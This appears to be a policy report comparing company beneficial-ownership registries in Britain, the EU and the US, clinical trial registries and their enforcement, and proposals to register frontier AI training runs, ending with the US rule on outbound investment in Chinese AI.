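Suppose that four investors each own 24% of a company and its founder owns the other 4%. None of them reaches the 25% ownership threshold. In Britain the company could tell the registrar that it has no one to report, provided nobody passes the control test either. In the EU it would name its managers. Under the original US rule it would have had to name its chief executive, but probably none of the four investors. If the four agree to vote together, British law treats each of them as holding the combined 96%, and the company must report them all, but an outsider would find it hard to prove an unwritten agreement.

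A chain of entities can have the same effect. Suppose an SPV owns 30% of a developer, and three people own 40%, 30% and 30% of the SPV. The new EU regulation multiplies the stakes along the chain, so the largest investor holds 40% of 30%, or 12%, which is well below the threshold. Britain counts an indirect holding only if the person has a majority stake in the entity that holds the shares, and none of the three does. If the SPV is a British company, the developer lists the SPV, and the SPV's entry lists all three people. If it is a Delaware or Cayman company, neither the SPV nor its owners need to appear.

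### Britain's public register

British companies must report their beneficial owners, called "people with significant control", to the national registrar, Companies House, which publishes the names online. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) defines them as people who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, have power over the appointment of directors, or have other significant influence.

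For years Companies House published the information it received without checking it. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness analysed the register and found about 4,000 supposed owners under the age of two and more than 335,000 companies that claimed to have no controlling owner, though some of those claims were surely true. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) mentions directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader. In 2018 the businessman Kevin Brewer became the first person convicted by a British court of filing false information. He had registered companies in politicians' names to show how easy it was.

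The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act of 2023 gave Companies House powers to question and reject filings and to remove false information. Companies House began using these powers in March 2024 and had removed 151,000 company addresses by June 2026, according to Credit Connect's *Report highlights Companies House register reform profgress* (2026). Many of those addresses belonged to people with no connection to the company.

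Since November 18, 2025, directors and controlling owners have also had to prove who they are, either through a government website or an authorised firm such as an accountant. New directors must do so before taking up the post, and new controlling owners within 14 days. Existing directors and controlling owners had deadlines spread over a year.

Compliance was poor in the first months. Spotlight on Corruption learned through a freedom of information request that Companies House sent 983,000 letters about non-compliance between November and May, and 183,000 controlling owners were in default in May. On-time filing of the annual statement in which companies confirm their details dropped to 55%, according to Law Debenture's *Companies House and ECCTA*. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reports that by the end of June, 55% of directors and only 42% of controlling owners had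 given Companies House proof of a verified identity, although many of the rest had not yet reached their deadline. Owners lagged partly because someone who is both a director and a controlling owner must submit a personal code for each role. ICAEW's *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance* (2026) explains that people easily overlook the second one.

The latest figures are much better. As of November 11, 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their annual statement, and another 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement (Salvador, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, 2026). A week later, Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) put compliance at around 90% of live companies, with more than 12 million appointments verified. The checks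 had led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for controlling owners.

These percentages count companies, so they are not directly comparable with June's percentages of people. The register holds about 5.5 million companies, so the remaining tenth is more than half a million. It probably includes many dormant businesses, but also the companies of anyone determined not to be identified. The penalties so far are unlikely to deter such people. In September 2026 a London court convicted three directors in the first prosecutions that the Insolvency Service, a government agency, had brought for failing to verify their identities. It fined them between £80 and £307 plus costs, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). Companies House plans to mark unverified people on the public register,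 which may matter more than a fine to a company that needs a bank loan.

An identity check establishes that a named person exists and is who they claim to be, but not that they own the shares, so a stand-in with a valid passport would pass. As of June, the government had no timetable for extending the checks to limited partnerships, corporate directors or the officers of companies that control other companies. The omission of limited partnerships would matter for AI finance because most venture funds take that form.

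### The European Union's retreat from public access

A 2015 EU directive required every member state to set up a registry and gave access to authorities, banks checking their customers, and others who could show a legitimate interest. A 2018 directive opened the company registries to any member of the public, following the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak from a law firm that created offshore companies.

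A Luxembourg company, Sovim, and an individual objected that strangers could learn about their wealth. On November 22, 2022, the EU's Court of Justice agreed and struck down the rule giving the general public access. The court accepted that fighting money laundering could justify a serious intrusion on privacy, but held that the intrusion must go no further than strictly necessary. Anyone with an internet connection could look up an owner for reasons unrelated to crime, then store the details and pass them on. The European Commission had argued that "legitimate interest" was too difficult to define, but the judges held that this difficulty did not justify opening the registries to everyone.

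Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed public access to their registries within days, and several other countries followed. The judgment had recognised that journalists and campaigners against money laundering have a legitimate interest in access, but many registries had no procedure for granting it.

A 2024 EU directive set out who has a legitimate interest in seeing beneficial ownership records, and member states had to put the rules in place by July 10, 2026. The directive presumes a legitimate interest for journalists, civil society groups and academics whose work concerns money laundering or related crimes. Someone about to do business with a company can also qualify. The registrar normally has 12 working days to decide on a request. Approval lasts three years and is recognized in other member states.

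These rules are more useful to a reporter who already suspects a particular company than to one looking for patterns. In the OpenLux investigation of 2021, *Le Monde* and its partners copied the entire Luxembourg register and searched it by person, which the official website did not allow. This let them connect companies that nobody had thought to look at together. An EU rule that published the individual investors in AI developers would probably face the same test of necessity, and a rule requiring confidential reports to a regulator would pass it more easily.

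### The United States builds a registry and empties it

The Corporate Transparency Act became law on January 1, 2021. It directed the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's anti-money-laundering office, to build a confidential database for law enforcement and other authorised users. FinCEN's rule took effect in 2024 and applied to about 32 million companies, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* by Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz.

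The Act and the rule exempted 23 categories of entity, largely because those entities already reported similar information elsewhere. The exemptions covered banks, insurers, listed companies, advisers to venture funds, and many funds run by registered advisers. Orrick reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that regulators of the exempt categories generally collect some information on ownership or control, but the type and amount vary.

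A company was also exempt as a "large operating company" if it had more than 20 full-time US employees, a US office and more than $5 million in annual US sales. The reasoning was that a business with staff and customers is unlikely to be a shell. OpenAI and Anthropic would easily have qualified. Safe Superintelligence, a developer that raised $1 billion in September 2024 with about ten employees and no product, would probably have had to file.

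Existing companies had until January 1, 2025, to report their owners. FinCEN had received roughly 10 million reports when a Texas judge blocked the Act nationwide on December 3, 2024. The Supreme Court suspended that order in January, but a second Texas order kept the deadline on hold until February 18. Less than two weeks later, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against Americans. On March 26, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), an interim rule, exempted them. Nobody can calculate a fair compliance rate from this history, because companies that waited had good reason to think the requirement might disappear.

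The final rule of August 2026 made the exemption permanent. Only a company formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still has to file, and it reports only its foreign owners. Bisanz and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 companies must still file. Foreign investment funds report even less. McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026) explains that a fund names one foreign person who controls it, or nobody if no foreigner does. A Cayman fund with a manager in California and money from a foreign government could therefore file a report that names no owner. Many such funds need not file at all, because holding shares in an American company does not usually require registration in a state.

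State law adds little to the narrowed federal rule. According to Debevoise's *FinCEN Finalizes Narrowed Beneficial Ownership Reporting Regime* (2026), New York is the only state with its own ownership reporting law, which applies only to limited liability companies formed abroad.

#### Treasury's case and the reply

The Treasury's main argument is cost. FinCEN estimated that the narrower rule would save businesses about $9 billion and 91.5 million hours a year, according to PPC Land's *FinCEN drops US ownership filings*. FinCEN put the cost of a first report at about $82 for a company with a simple structure and as much as $2,593 for a complex one. The Treasury now says its earlier rule was "inadequately appreciative of business burden", as quoted in Venable's *FinCEN Finalizes a "Permanent" Corporate Transparency Act Rule*. Secretary Scott Bessent says in the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently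 Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that the change does not compromise national security.

The law lets the Treasury exempt a class of companies only if collecting their information would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to investigators. FinCEN argues that the risk is concentrated in foreign companies and that banks are still required to ask new corporate customers who owns them.

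The bank checks are a weaker substitute because each bank keeps its own records, so an investigator has to know which bank to ask. FinCEN plans to propose changes to those checks, with a target date of March 2027. Banks had hoped to use the federal database for the same checks, according to *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026).

Cost does not justify FinCEN's plan to delete the reports either, because deletion cannot recover what companies have already spent. FinCEN estimated that the original rule would cost $22.7 billion in its first year and that American businesses had already incurred about 40% of that, or around $9 billion. Deletion would protect the people who filed from a leak.

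Prosecutors and transparency groups object that criminals use American shell companies as readily as foreign ones. In FACT Coalition's *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury’s Rule Rolling Back Protections*, Nelson Bunn of the National District Attorneys Association says the exemption for domestic companies makes it much harder to tell bad actors from legitimate businesses. In *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*, Scott Greytak of Transparency International U.S. says the exemption frustrates investigations of drug cartels just as the administration says it is pressing them hardest. GAO reported in May 2026 that the Treasury had taken no steps to address the gaps in ownership information that the exemption created.

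Neither side can cite much experience with the database. FinCEN opened it in phases and was still preparing for the second phase in March 2026, according to a separate GAO report that describes audits of four pilot agencies. The critics have ample evidence that criminals misuse shell companies, but very little that this registry has helped catch any of them. The Treasury decided that the domestic reports were not highly useful at a time when most investigators could not yet use them.

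The Corporate Transparency Act remains law after the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to it on October 5, 2026, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*. A later administration could therefore restore the reporting requirement by writing a new rule, but it would have to collect the data again. On October 27, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion of records. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) says that FinCEN gave the public no chance to comment on the deletion and that the records might include evidence of unsolved crimes. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting them.

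FATF upgraded the United States on ownership transparency in 2024 because of the Act, according to the FACT Coalition. Its assessors returned in March 2026 (FATF, 2026), when the interim exemption was in force. They rated US ownership transparency "Low" and placed the country in enhanced follow-up, a closer form of monitoring (Pycraft, 2026, *FATF US evaluation 2026*).

### What the registries have changed

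Nobody seems to have measured how many crimes a registry has helped to detect, though its use is easier to count. Spotlight on Corruption reports that users searched the British register 16 billion times in 2025, but software run by banks and data firms presumably made most of those searches. A 2019 review for the British government found that police and other agencies used the ownership data in investigations alongside other sources. By June 2026, Companies House's referrals to the Insolvency Service had led to 19 investigations, a small number for a register of 5.5 million companies, though enforcement was only beginning.

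The clearest change in company formation was among Scottish limited partnerships, which money launderers from the former Soviet Union had favoured. Britain made these partnerships name their controlling owners in 2017. Global Witness found that new registrations in the last quarter of that year were 80% below their peak two years earlier. Press attention and police interest had grown over the same period, so the drop cannot be attributed to the reporting rule alone. Journalists also noticed more registrations of similar partnerships in Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic, which suggests that some of the business moved there.

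Studies of how ownership disclosure affects property purchases have had mixed results. In 2022 Britain began to require foreign companies that own British property to register their beneficial owners. Matthew Collin, Florian Hollenbach and David Szakonyi found that purchases by companies in tax havens then fell. They also studied an American programme in which title insurers confidentially reported the owners of companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. They found no detectable effect on such purchases, and suggested that buyers had little reason to fear checks or penalties. The results may also differ partly because the British register was public and the American one was not.

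In 2023 Arun Advani and colleagues at Warwick and the London School of Economics found that the British property register did not publicly identify the owners of about 71% of the properties held through overseas shell companies. In many cases the company was held through a trust, and the register did not make the details of trusts public.

Journalists have made the most visible use of open registries. The OpenLux reporters linked Luxembourg companies to politicians, athletes and people suspected of organised crime. Transparency International examined the same data and found that most of the country's investment funds had named no beneficial owner. That was often lawful, because a fund with many investors may have nobody who owns more than 25%.

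### OpenAI under the 25% line

The owners of a venture-backed AI developer are spread out in much the same way. As a rough test, OpenAI's published shareholdings when it reorganised in October 2025 were about 27% for Microsoft, about 26% for the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, and 47% for employees and other investors.

If OpenAI were a British company, it would have had to list Microsoft on its beneficial ownership register, because a company on a recognised stock exchange can be listed in place of its own shareholders. The foundation would probably not have been listed, even though it appoints OpenAI's board. British rules require a company to list the person who controls a foreign non-profit rather than the non-profit itself, and it is not obvious that anyone controls the foundation. No other shareholder held more than 25%.

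OpenAI's $122 billion round in early 2026 could have taken Microsoft's stake below the 25% disclosure threshold. If the $852 billion valuation includes the new money, the new shares make up about 14% of the company, and a 27% holder that bought none of them would end up with about 23%. Microsoft would have needed to invest roughly $16 billion in the round to stay above 25%. Otherwise, it could have dropped off the register with a stake still worth nearly $200 billion.

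The register would also omit most of the investors' powers. Microsoft has a contractual right to use OpenAI's models that does not depend on the size of its stake. A venture fund with 3% of a developer might hold a seat on the board, a veto over a sale of the company and a right to see its accounts. British guidance treats vetoes that only protect a minority investor as ordinary, and one seat does not amount to power over the board. An investor who could dictate the business plan would meet the control test, and Companies House notes that an investor with board-level authority can meet it too. But the developer itself decides whether an investor meets the test, based on agreements that it does not publish.

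Lawmakers could lower the ownership threshold for disclosure, as New York has done by asking frontier AI developers to name owners of 5% or more. At OpenAI's valuation, however, a 5% stake is worth about $43 billion, so a foreign government could invest $10 billion and still own little more than 1%.

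## Clinical trial registries

A clinical trial registry is a public database in which medical researchers describe an experiment on patients before it begins and post its results after it ends. It holds a dated plan that anyone can later compare with what the researchers did, whereas fund reports and ownership registers record who holds what on a given day. Several writers on AI want developers to register large training runs in a similar way.

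### How unfavourable results disappeared

If a drug company runs ten trials and publishes only the four that went well, doctors who read those four papers will think the drug works better than it does, even if each paper is accurate. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) lists four medicines with this kind of history, including the antidepressant paroxetine and the epilepsy drug gabapentin. Evidence that they might not work for some uses, or might do harm, became public only after lawsuits opened the companies' files. Earlier research on drugs for depression, anxiety and psychosis found that companies published nearly every positive trial, but that 80–90% of trials with negative or unclear results were either never published or published in a form that suggested success.

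Researchers can also hide a bad result inside a trial they publish. A trial of a painkiller might measure pain after four weeks and after twelve, on two scales, along with sleep, mood and the use of other medicines. By the usual statistical standard, a treatment that does nothing has a 5% chance of showing a difference on any one measure. With 20 independent measures, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real measures overlap, so the true figure is lower, but researchers who can choose their main measure after seeing the data will often find a favorable result to report.

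Registries address both problems in two steps. Before the trial starts, its sponsor (the company, university or hospital responsible for it) registers the treatment, the planned number of patients, the expected end date and the outcomes it will measure. One or more of these is the primary outcome, which is used to judge whether the trial succeeded. After the trial, the sponsor posts a summary of the results in a standard format, including the harms that patients suffered. Anyone can then see if a registered trial has no posted results, and a sponsor cannot easily replace a registered outcome with a more favorable one unnoticed.

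### From a journal policy to a federal rule

Congress ordered a US registry of clinical trials in 1997, and the National Library of Medicine opened it in 2000 as ClinicalTrials.gov. At first, few trials had to register. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of several leading journals, made registration a condition of publication. The registry's staff counted 13,153 entries in May of that year and 22,714 in October. The policy had no legal force, and some journals continued to publish unregistered trials.

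The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 required sponsors to register most trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. It excluded phase 1 trials, which are small early tests of safety, and feasibility studies of devices. At first sponsors had to post results only for approved products. A rule in force since January 18, 2017 extended this requirement to products that are never approved, where bad results are most likely, and clarified which trials the law covers.

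A sponsor must now register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and report results within a year of the "primary completion date", when researchers take the last measurement of the primary outcome. The FDA can fine violators up to $10,000 a day, adjusted for inflation, and the government can withhold grants. But the law covers under 15% of the studies registered between 2017 and 2023, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025). For the rest, the duty is ethical. The Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's code for research on humans, has called for registration since 2008 and for reporting results since 2013, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

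### How many sponsors comply

The best public count comes from *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*, by DeVito and Goldacre at the University of Oxford. On January 18, 2021, four years after the rule took effect, they downloaded the whole registry, picked out 27,645 trials that the law appeared to cover, and checked each trial against the duties that applied to it.

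| Duty | Trials assessed | Share that complied | Median delay when late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register within 21 days of the first patient | 27,645 | 88.4% | 111 days |
| Confirm the entry is accurate once a year | 16,709 | 75.6% | 275 days |
| Request any delay in reporting before the deadline | 1,354 | 66.0% | 72 days |
| Post results within a year | 8,863 | 39.5% | Not given |
| Attach the trial's protocol and analysis plan to the results | 5,449 | 99.1% | Not given |

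Of the 8,863 trials whose results were due, 6,099 (68.8%) had reported them by the day the data were downloaded. The count relies on public data and on inferences about which trials the law covers. It also leaves out trials that were never registered, because it is drawn from the registry itself.

The FDA, which can see information that outsiders cannot, reached a similar figure in 2026, finding no results for 29.6% of the trials that were highly likely to be covered and past their deadline. On March 30 it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily.

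Companies report more reliably than universities. In the Oxford data, industry sponsors posted 45.2% of due results on time, and all other sponsors together about 35%. *The TrialsTracker* (Powell-Smith, Goldacre and colleagues, 2016) had earlier found a wider gap among 25,927 completed trials worldwide. It included many trials outside the US law and accepted results in either the registry or a journal. Industry had left 27.2% of its trials unreported, compared with 56.4% for a group made up largely of universities and hospitals. Companies also differed widely from one another. Sanofi had not reported 285 of its 435 trials, while Shire had reported all 96 of its trials.

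A sponsor's size seems to matter even more than its type. DeVito and Goldacre found that sponsors with 11 or fewer registered trials posted 19.4% of their results on time, while those with 988 or more posted 66.5%. Tidmarsh writes in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity* that large companies have whole departments for regulatory paperwork. Universities often leave the task to the individual researcher, who may change jobs before the results are due. According to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey published in 2018 found that only 35% of academic organisations had a policy on reporting results.

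Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time of the March letters, accused companies of suppressing bad news. The lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, think most failures to report come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. The poor record of small sponsors fits their view better, although a company that withheld results deliberately could easily look like one that forgot to report them.

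### Fines that nobody has paid

The FDA does not appear to have fined anyone under the law. It must first send a formal notice of noncompliance and allow 30 days for a correction. It sent its first notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. As of July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement pages listed eight notices and no penalties. In October the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026).

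The FDA did not finish its policy on fines for trial reporting violations until August 2020, as Oakes reported in *Penalty policy for trial reporting violations finalized* (2020). The agency usually begins with a preliminary notice, and Wicks and Clissold count 232 of those since 2013. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to do more. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency agreed in reply to publish its preliminary notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion over enforcement.

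Califf and colleagues, who include FDA officials, defend this approach. They write that the sequence of notices has been very effective for the trials that receive them. They add that the agency must gather evidence that the law covers a trial before it can act, and must choose cases by their risk to public health because the same staff monitor other aspects of trials. Even if they are right, a sponsor deciding whether to report will consider how likely it is to receive a notice. The agency sent 232 preliminary notices in 13 years, while a single mailing covered more than 3,000 apparent violations.

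### How sponsors get round the registry

Late registration is the simplest way to defeat the purpose of a registry, because a sponsor that registers after the data have started to come in can name whichever outcome looks promising. In the Oxford data, sponsors registered a quarter of the late trials at least 354 days after the deadline. Many late sponsors were probably careless rather than dishonest, and researchers in a blinded trial should not know which patients received the drug, but a reader of the registry can't tell such cases from deliberate manipulation.

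A sponsor can also register on time but leave the outcome vague. "Improvement in pain" fits any scale and any date, so the sponsor can choose both once it knows which ones make the results look best. The CONSORT reporting guidelines, which hundreds of journals endorse, therefore say that researchers should specify how and when they measured each outcome.

Even when a registry entry is precise, researchers may report different outcomes. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes specified before each trial began with those reported in the published paper. If the paper declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported, since there can be good reasons to change a plan.

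The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the authors had not declared as new, more than five per trial. The team sent the journals a letter for each of the 58 trials, out of 67, that needed a correction, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, although both endorsed CONSORT.

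COMPare did not look into motives, and some of the discrepancies were surely harmless. But an earlier review that the team cites found 27 studies of outcome switching, eight of which had checked whether it made the results look better. In those eight, the switches favoured statistically significant results in about half of the trials.

Delay certificates let a company that is seeking approval for a new product, or for a new use of an old one, lawfully postpone its results for up to two more years, mainly to protect commercial secrets. Industry sponsors accounted for 89% of the 1,354 certificates that DeVito and Goldacre examined. A third of the requests came in after the results were due, so some of the certificates covered existing delays.

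Sponsors can also edit their entries. If a sponsor keeps pushing back a trial's expected completion date, the apparent deadline for reporting results moves back too. Sponsors can cancel a results submission before the registry's staff finish checking it. The Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, a guide to a monitoring website run by an Oxford research group, lists cancelled results as a separate category of overdue trial.

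ClinicalTrials.gov keeps a public archive of every version of every entry, so readers can see what a sponsor has changed. Suppose a sponsor registers "pain at 12 weeks" in January, enrols its first patient in February and changes the entry to "pain at four weeks" in November. The current page shows only four weeks, but the archive has the January version and the date of the change. COMPare depended on these archives because only 29 of its 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. For the others, the team looked for the last registry entry dated before the first patient enrolled.

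An archive doesn't fix entries that were late or vague from the beginning, and someone has to read the archive. COMPare's researchers spent between one and seven hours on each trial before senior team members rechecked the work.

### What improved after registration began

Zou and colleagues studied 142 trials that supported the FDA's approval of 37 neurological and psychiatric drugs between 2005 and 2014. Of the 101 trials that were too early to be covered by the 2007 law, 64% were registered and 10% had results in the registry. All 41 trials that the law covered were registered and had results there.

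The standard for comparison was the FDA's own reading of each trial, because companies must give the agency their full data when they apply for approval. Before the law, 29 trials had negative or unclear results. Companies left 10 unpublished and published seven more in a misleading way. Among the trials that the law covered, six had such results, and all six appeared in journals, one with a misleading interpretation.

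Six trials is a very small sample. If companies had kept publishing disappointing trials at the old rate of 19 in 29, there would still have been about an 8% chance of all six being published. The study also includes only approved drugs, whose makers were under close FDA scrutiny, so it cannot be used to estimate how often companies publish trials of drugs they abandon.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reports a larger change in heart research. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, but none of the earlier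 ones had.

Registration could plausibly explain much of the fall. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose their main measure afterwards, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, close to the rate before 2000. Kaplan and Irvin also looked for other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo had hardly changed (60% before and 64% after), so tougher comparisons were not the reason. Unpublished failures were not the reason either, because the agency's large trials are nearly always published.

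The dates are a problem for this account, because the paper lists 18 of the 25 later trials as first funded before the registry opened in 2000. Most of these had probably enrolled patients by the time they registered, so registration cannot have shaped their original plans, though it may have held the researchers to those plans when they published.

Both studies compare an earlier period with a later one, and much else changed in between. Ordinary heart care improved, which left new treatments less room to show a benefit. The heart institute became more closely involved in running its trials. In psychiatry, the journals' policy, the lawsuits over hidden results and the campaigns for openness all arrived within a few years of the law. Because every later heart trial had registered and no earlier one had, the effect of registration cannot be separated from the effects of other changes around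 2000. A more convincing test would check whether similar trials not covered by the law also improved over the same years. Both papers include the caveat that their designs cannot establish cause.

### Why journals may have done more than fines

Registration and results reporting fall under the same law, with the same unused fine, yet sponsors registered 88.4% of trials on time and posted only 39.5% of results on time. The leading journals may explain part of this gap, because they require registration but don't require results in the registry. Registering is also much less work than reporting results. However, the number of registry entries grew by nearly three quarters in five months of 2005, before Congress had passed the law, which suggests that the journals' requirement did influence sponsors.

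A journal editor who refuses to publish an unregistered trial has several advantages over an agency that threatens a fine. The researcher has to supply the registration number, which the editor can check in a moment. The editor does not need to prove that a law covers the trial or send a series of notices. Refusal is also a serious penalty for university scientists whose careers depend on publications, and it is certain and hard to reverse because registering after the trial does not meet the journal's condition.

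The 99.1% figure for protocols may have a similar explanation. The registry's staff check each submission before posting it, so a sponsor that has already done the work of submitting results has good reason to attach a missing protocol.

Journals are much weaker enforcers once they have the paper. The five journals in COMPare all endorsed the rules on outcomes, but their editors failed to enforce them or, in some cases, to understand them. Checking for a registration number takes a minute, while comparing registered and reported outcomes takes hours and might lose the journal an important article. Editors also have no leverage over a company that doesn't care about publishing a failed trial.

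Automated trackers are an inexpensive way to reveal the remaining reporting failures. The FDA does not track compliance publicly, according to the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, so the institute does so with software that regularly downloads the registry and identifies trials the law probably covers. The software allows 30 days beyond the deadline, and the full two-year extension for any trial with a delay certificate. It then ranks sponsors by name and calculates the fines the government could have imposed, at $11,569 a day. The sponsor of a trial one year past the grace period would owe about $4.2 million.

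Powell-Smith and colleagues argued that sponsors would improve if doctors, funders and patients could see who was failing. The evidence for this is thin in the United States. UAEM used the tracker to write to sponsors with poor records, and its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that compliance among 39 of them rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. Compliance fell at some of them, and there was no comparison group. The share of results posted on time was 40.9% in the Oxford team's first study and 39.5% in its second, although the tracker had been running since 2018. Sponsors may have used it mainly to find and post overdue results, which would raise the share posted eventually but not the share posted on time.

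Trackers probably work better when somebody with authority uses them. A related tracker had shown that some British universities were breaching European reporting rules. In January 2019 the chair of the House of Commons science committee wrote to those universities, and many of them cleared much of their reporting backlog. The committee could call their leaders to explain themselves in public, though it could not fine them.

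### Registering a training run in advance

Some existing rules in the EU and US states require notices about large training runs, but none combines a dated public plan with results due afterwards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends first requiring developers to notify the government of planned frontier runs. As the risks grow, developers would also have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and regulators might eventually have to approve some runs beforehand. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes the comparison with medicine explicit and proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans with an authority. The authority could screen the plans automatically, which would be much faster than the FDA's or an ethics committee's review of a trial. A researcher who skipped registration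 could hardly claim to have broken a restriction by accident.

A training run would suit a registry. It is expensive and developers plan it months ahead, so they could describe it before it starts. An entry might give the planned number of operations, the location of the chips, the start date, the planned safety tests and the scores at which the developer would stop the run. Afterwards the developer would report the actual figures and the test results. The companies involved are few and large, and in medicine the largest sponsors reported most reliably.

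Advance registration may be most valuable for safety tests. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities with many different prompts, tools and time limits, then publish the most reassuring result, much as a drug company can pick its best outcome. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that experiments that take seconds and cost a dollar need registration more than expensive ones, because researchers can try many variations and leave no trace in the final paper. The paper was responding to some researchers' claim that registering such experiments is pointless. If a developer had registered a biology test with 100 attempts per question and later reported a score based on one attempt, an archive of versions would expose the change.

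A clinical trial begins when the first patient enrols, but the start of a training run is harder to define. Developers experiment with smaller models, restart failed runs and train old models further. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) notes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was originally a family of eight models and later grew to at least fifty. A developer could divide one large run into several registered ones, or register none of them by calling each an experiment. The results are also harder to predict than those of a drug trial, which tests a narrow question, because a developer often does not know what abilities a larger model will have until it has trained it.

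Publicity is another obstacle, because competitors could learn from a public entry for a training run how much computing a developer had secured and when to expect its next model. McKernon and colleagues therefore want a largely confidential registry under direct government control. Trial registries, however, work partly because anyone can search them, and outsiders in Oxford published counts that the FDA had not. With a confidential registry, the government could still keep every version of an entry, but outsiders could not track late filings unless it released at least the dates and the names of developers who filed late.

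For now, the same paper would require registration only before a model's public release, because earlier entries would be less accurate and would include many models that developers never release. It accepts that a model can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals it, and argues that governments should eventually require registration during development. With registration only at release, a regulator would learn of a training run after the developer had finished it, too late to question the decision to train.

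Experts have been only moderately enthusiastic about earlier registration. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 specialists about 27 safety measures, including the registration of large training runs. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible, but registration was not among the eight priorities, which included independent audits and incident reports. Some respondents thought that registration would give governments a better view of development but achieve little without enforcement powers.

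Medicine's experience suggests that the power to refuse publication or approval may matter more than the power to fine, but AI developers ask for very little that anyone could refuse. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require registration and recommends that they do. A conference could require it from academics, but the companies that train the largest models can announce them on their own websites. These companies also usually need no regulator's approval, whereas a drug company must eventually show its trials to the FDA to sell a drug.

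McKernon and colleagues propose a substitute: businesses would have to check that a model is registered before using it, with fines based on the developer's turnover as a backup. A large customer such as a bank would probably comply, since this is as easy as checking that a trial is registered, as journal editors do. The requirement would not affect a developer that used its model only internally. That developer would still need chips, and a cloud company could refuse to start a very large job without a registration number, unless the developer owned the data centre.

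## The American rule on investments in Chinese AI

Under one American rule, whether an investor must report a deal already depends on the size of a training run. Since January 2, 2025, US investors have had to notify the Treasury of investments in many Chinese AI developers, and they may not invest in those that train the largest models.

President Joe Biden ordered the programme in August 2023. The U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) explains its premise that American investors bring a company management advice, introductions to skilled staff and a reputation that attracts other backers, as well as money. A Chinese developer could probably replace the money more easily than the other benefits.

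### Which investors and deals it covers

The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) applies to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies and funds organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. A US parent must also report notifiable deals by foreign entities it controls and take all reasonable steps to stop prohibited ones. Managing a fund counts as control, so a Californian firm that advises a Cayman fund has these duties even if all the money in the fund is foreign.

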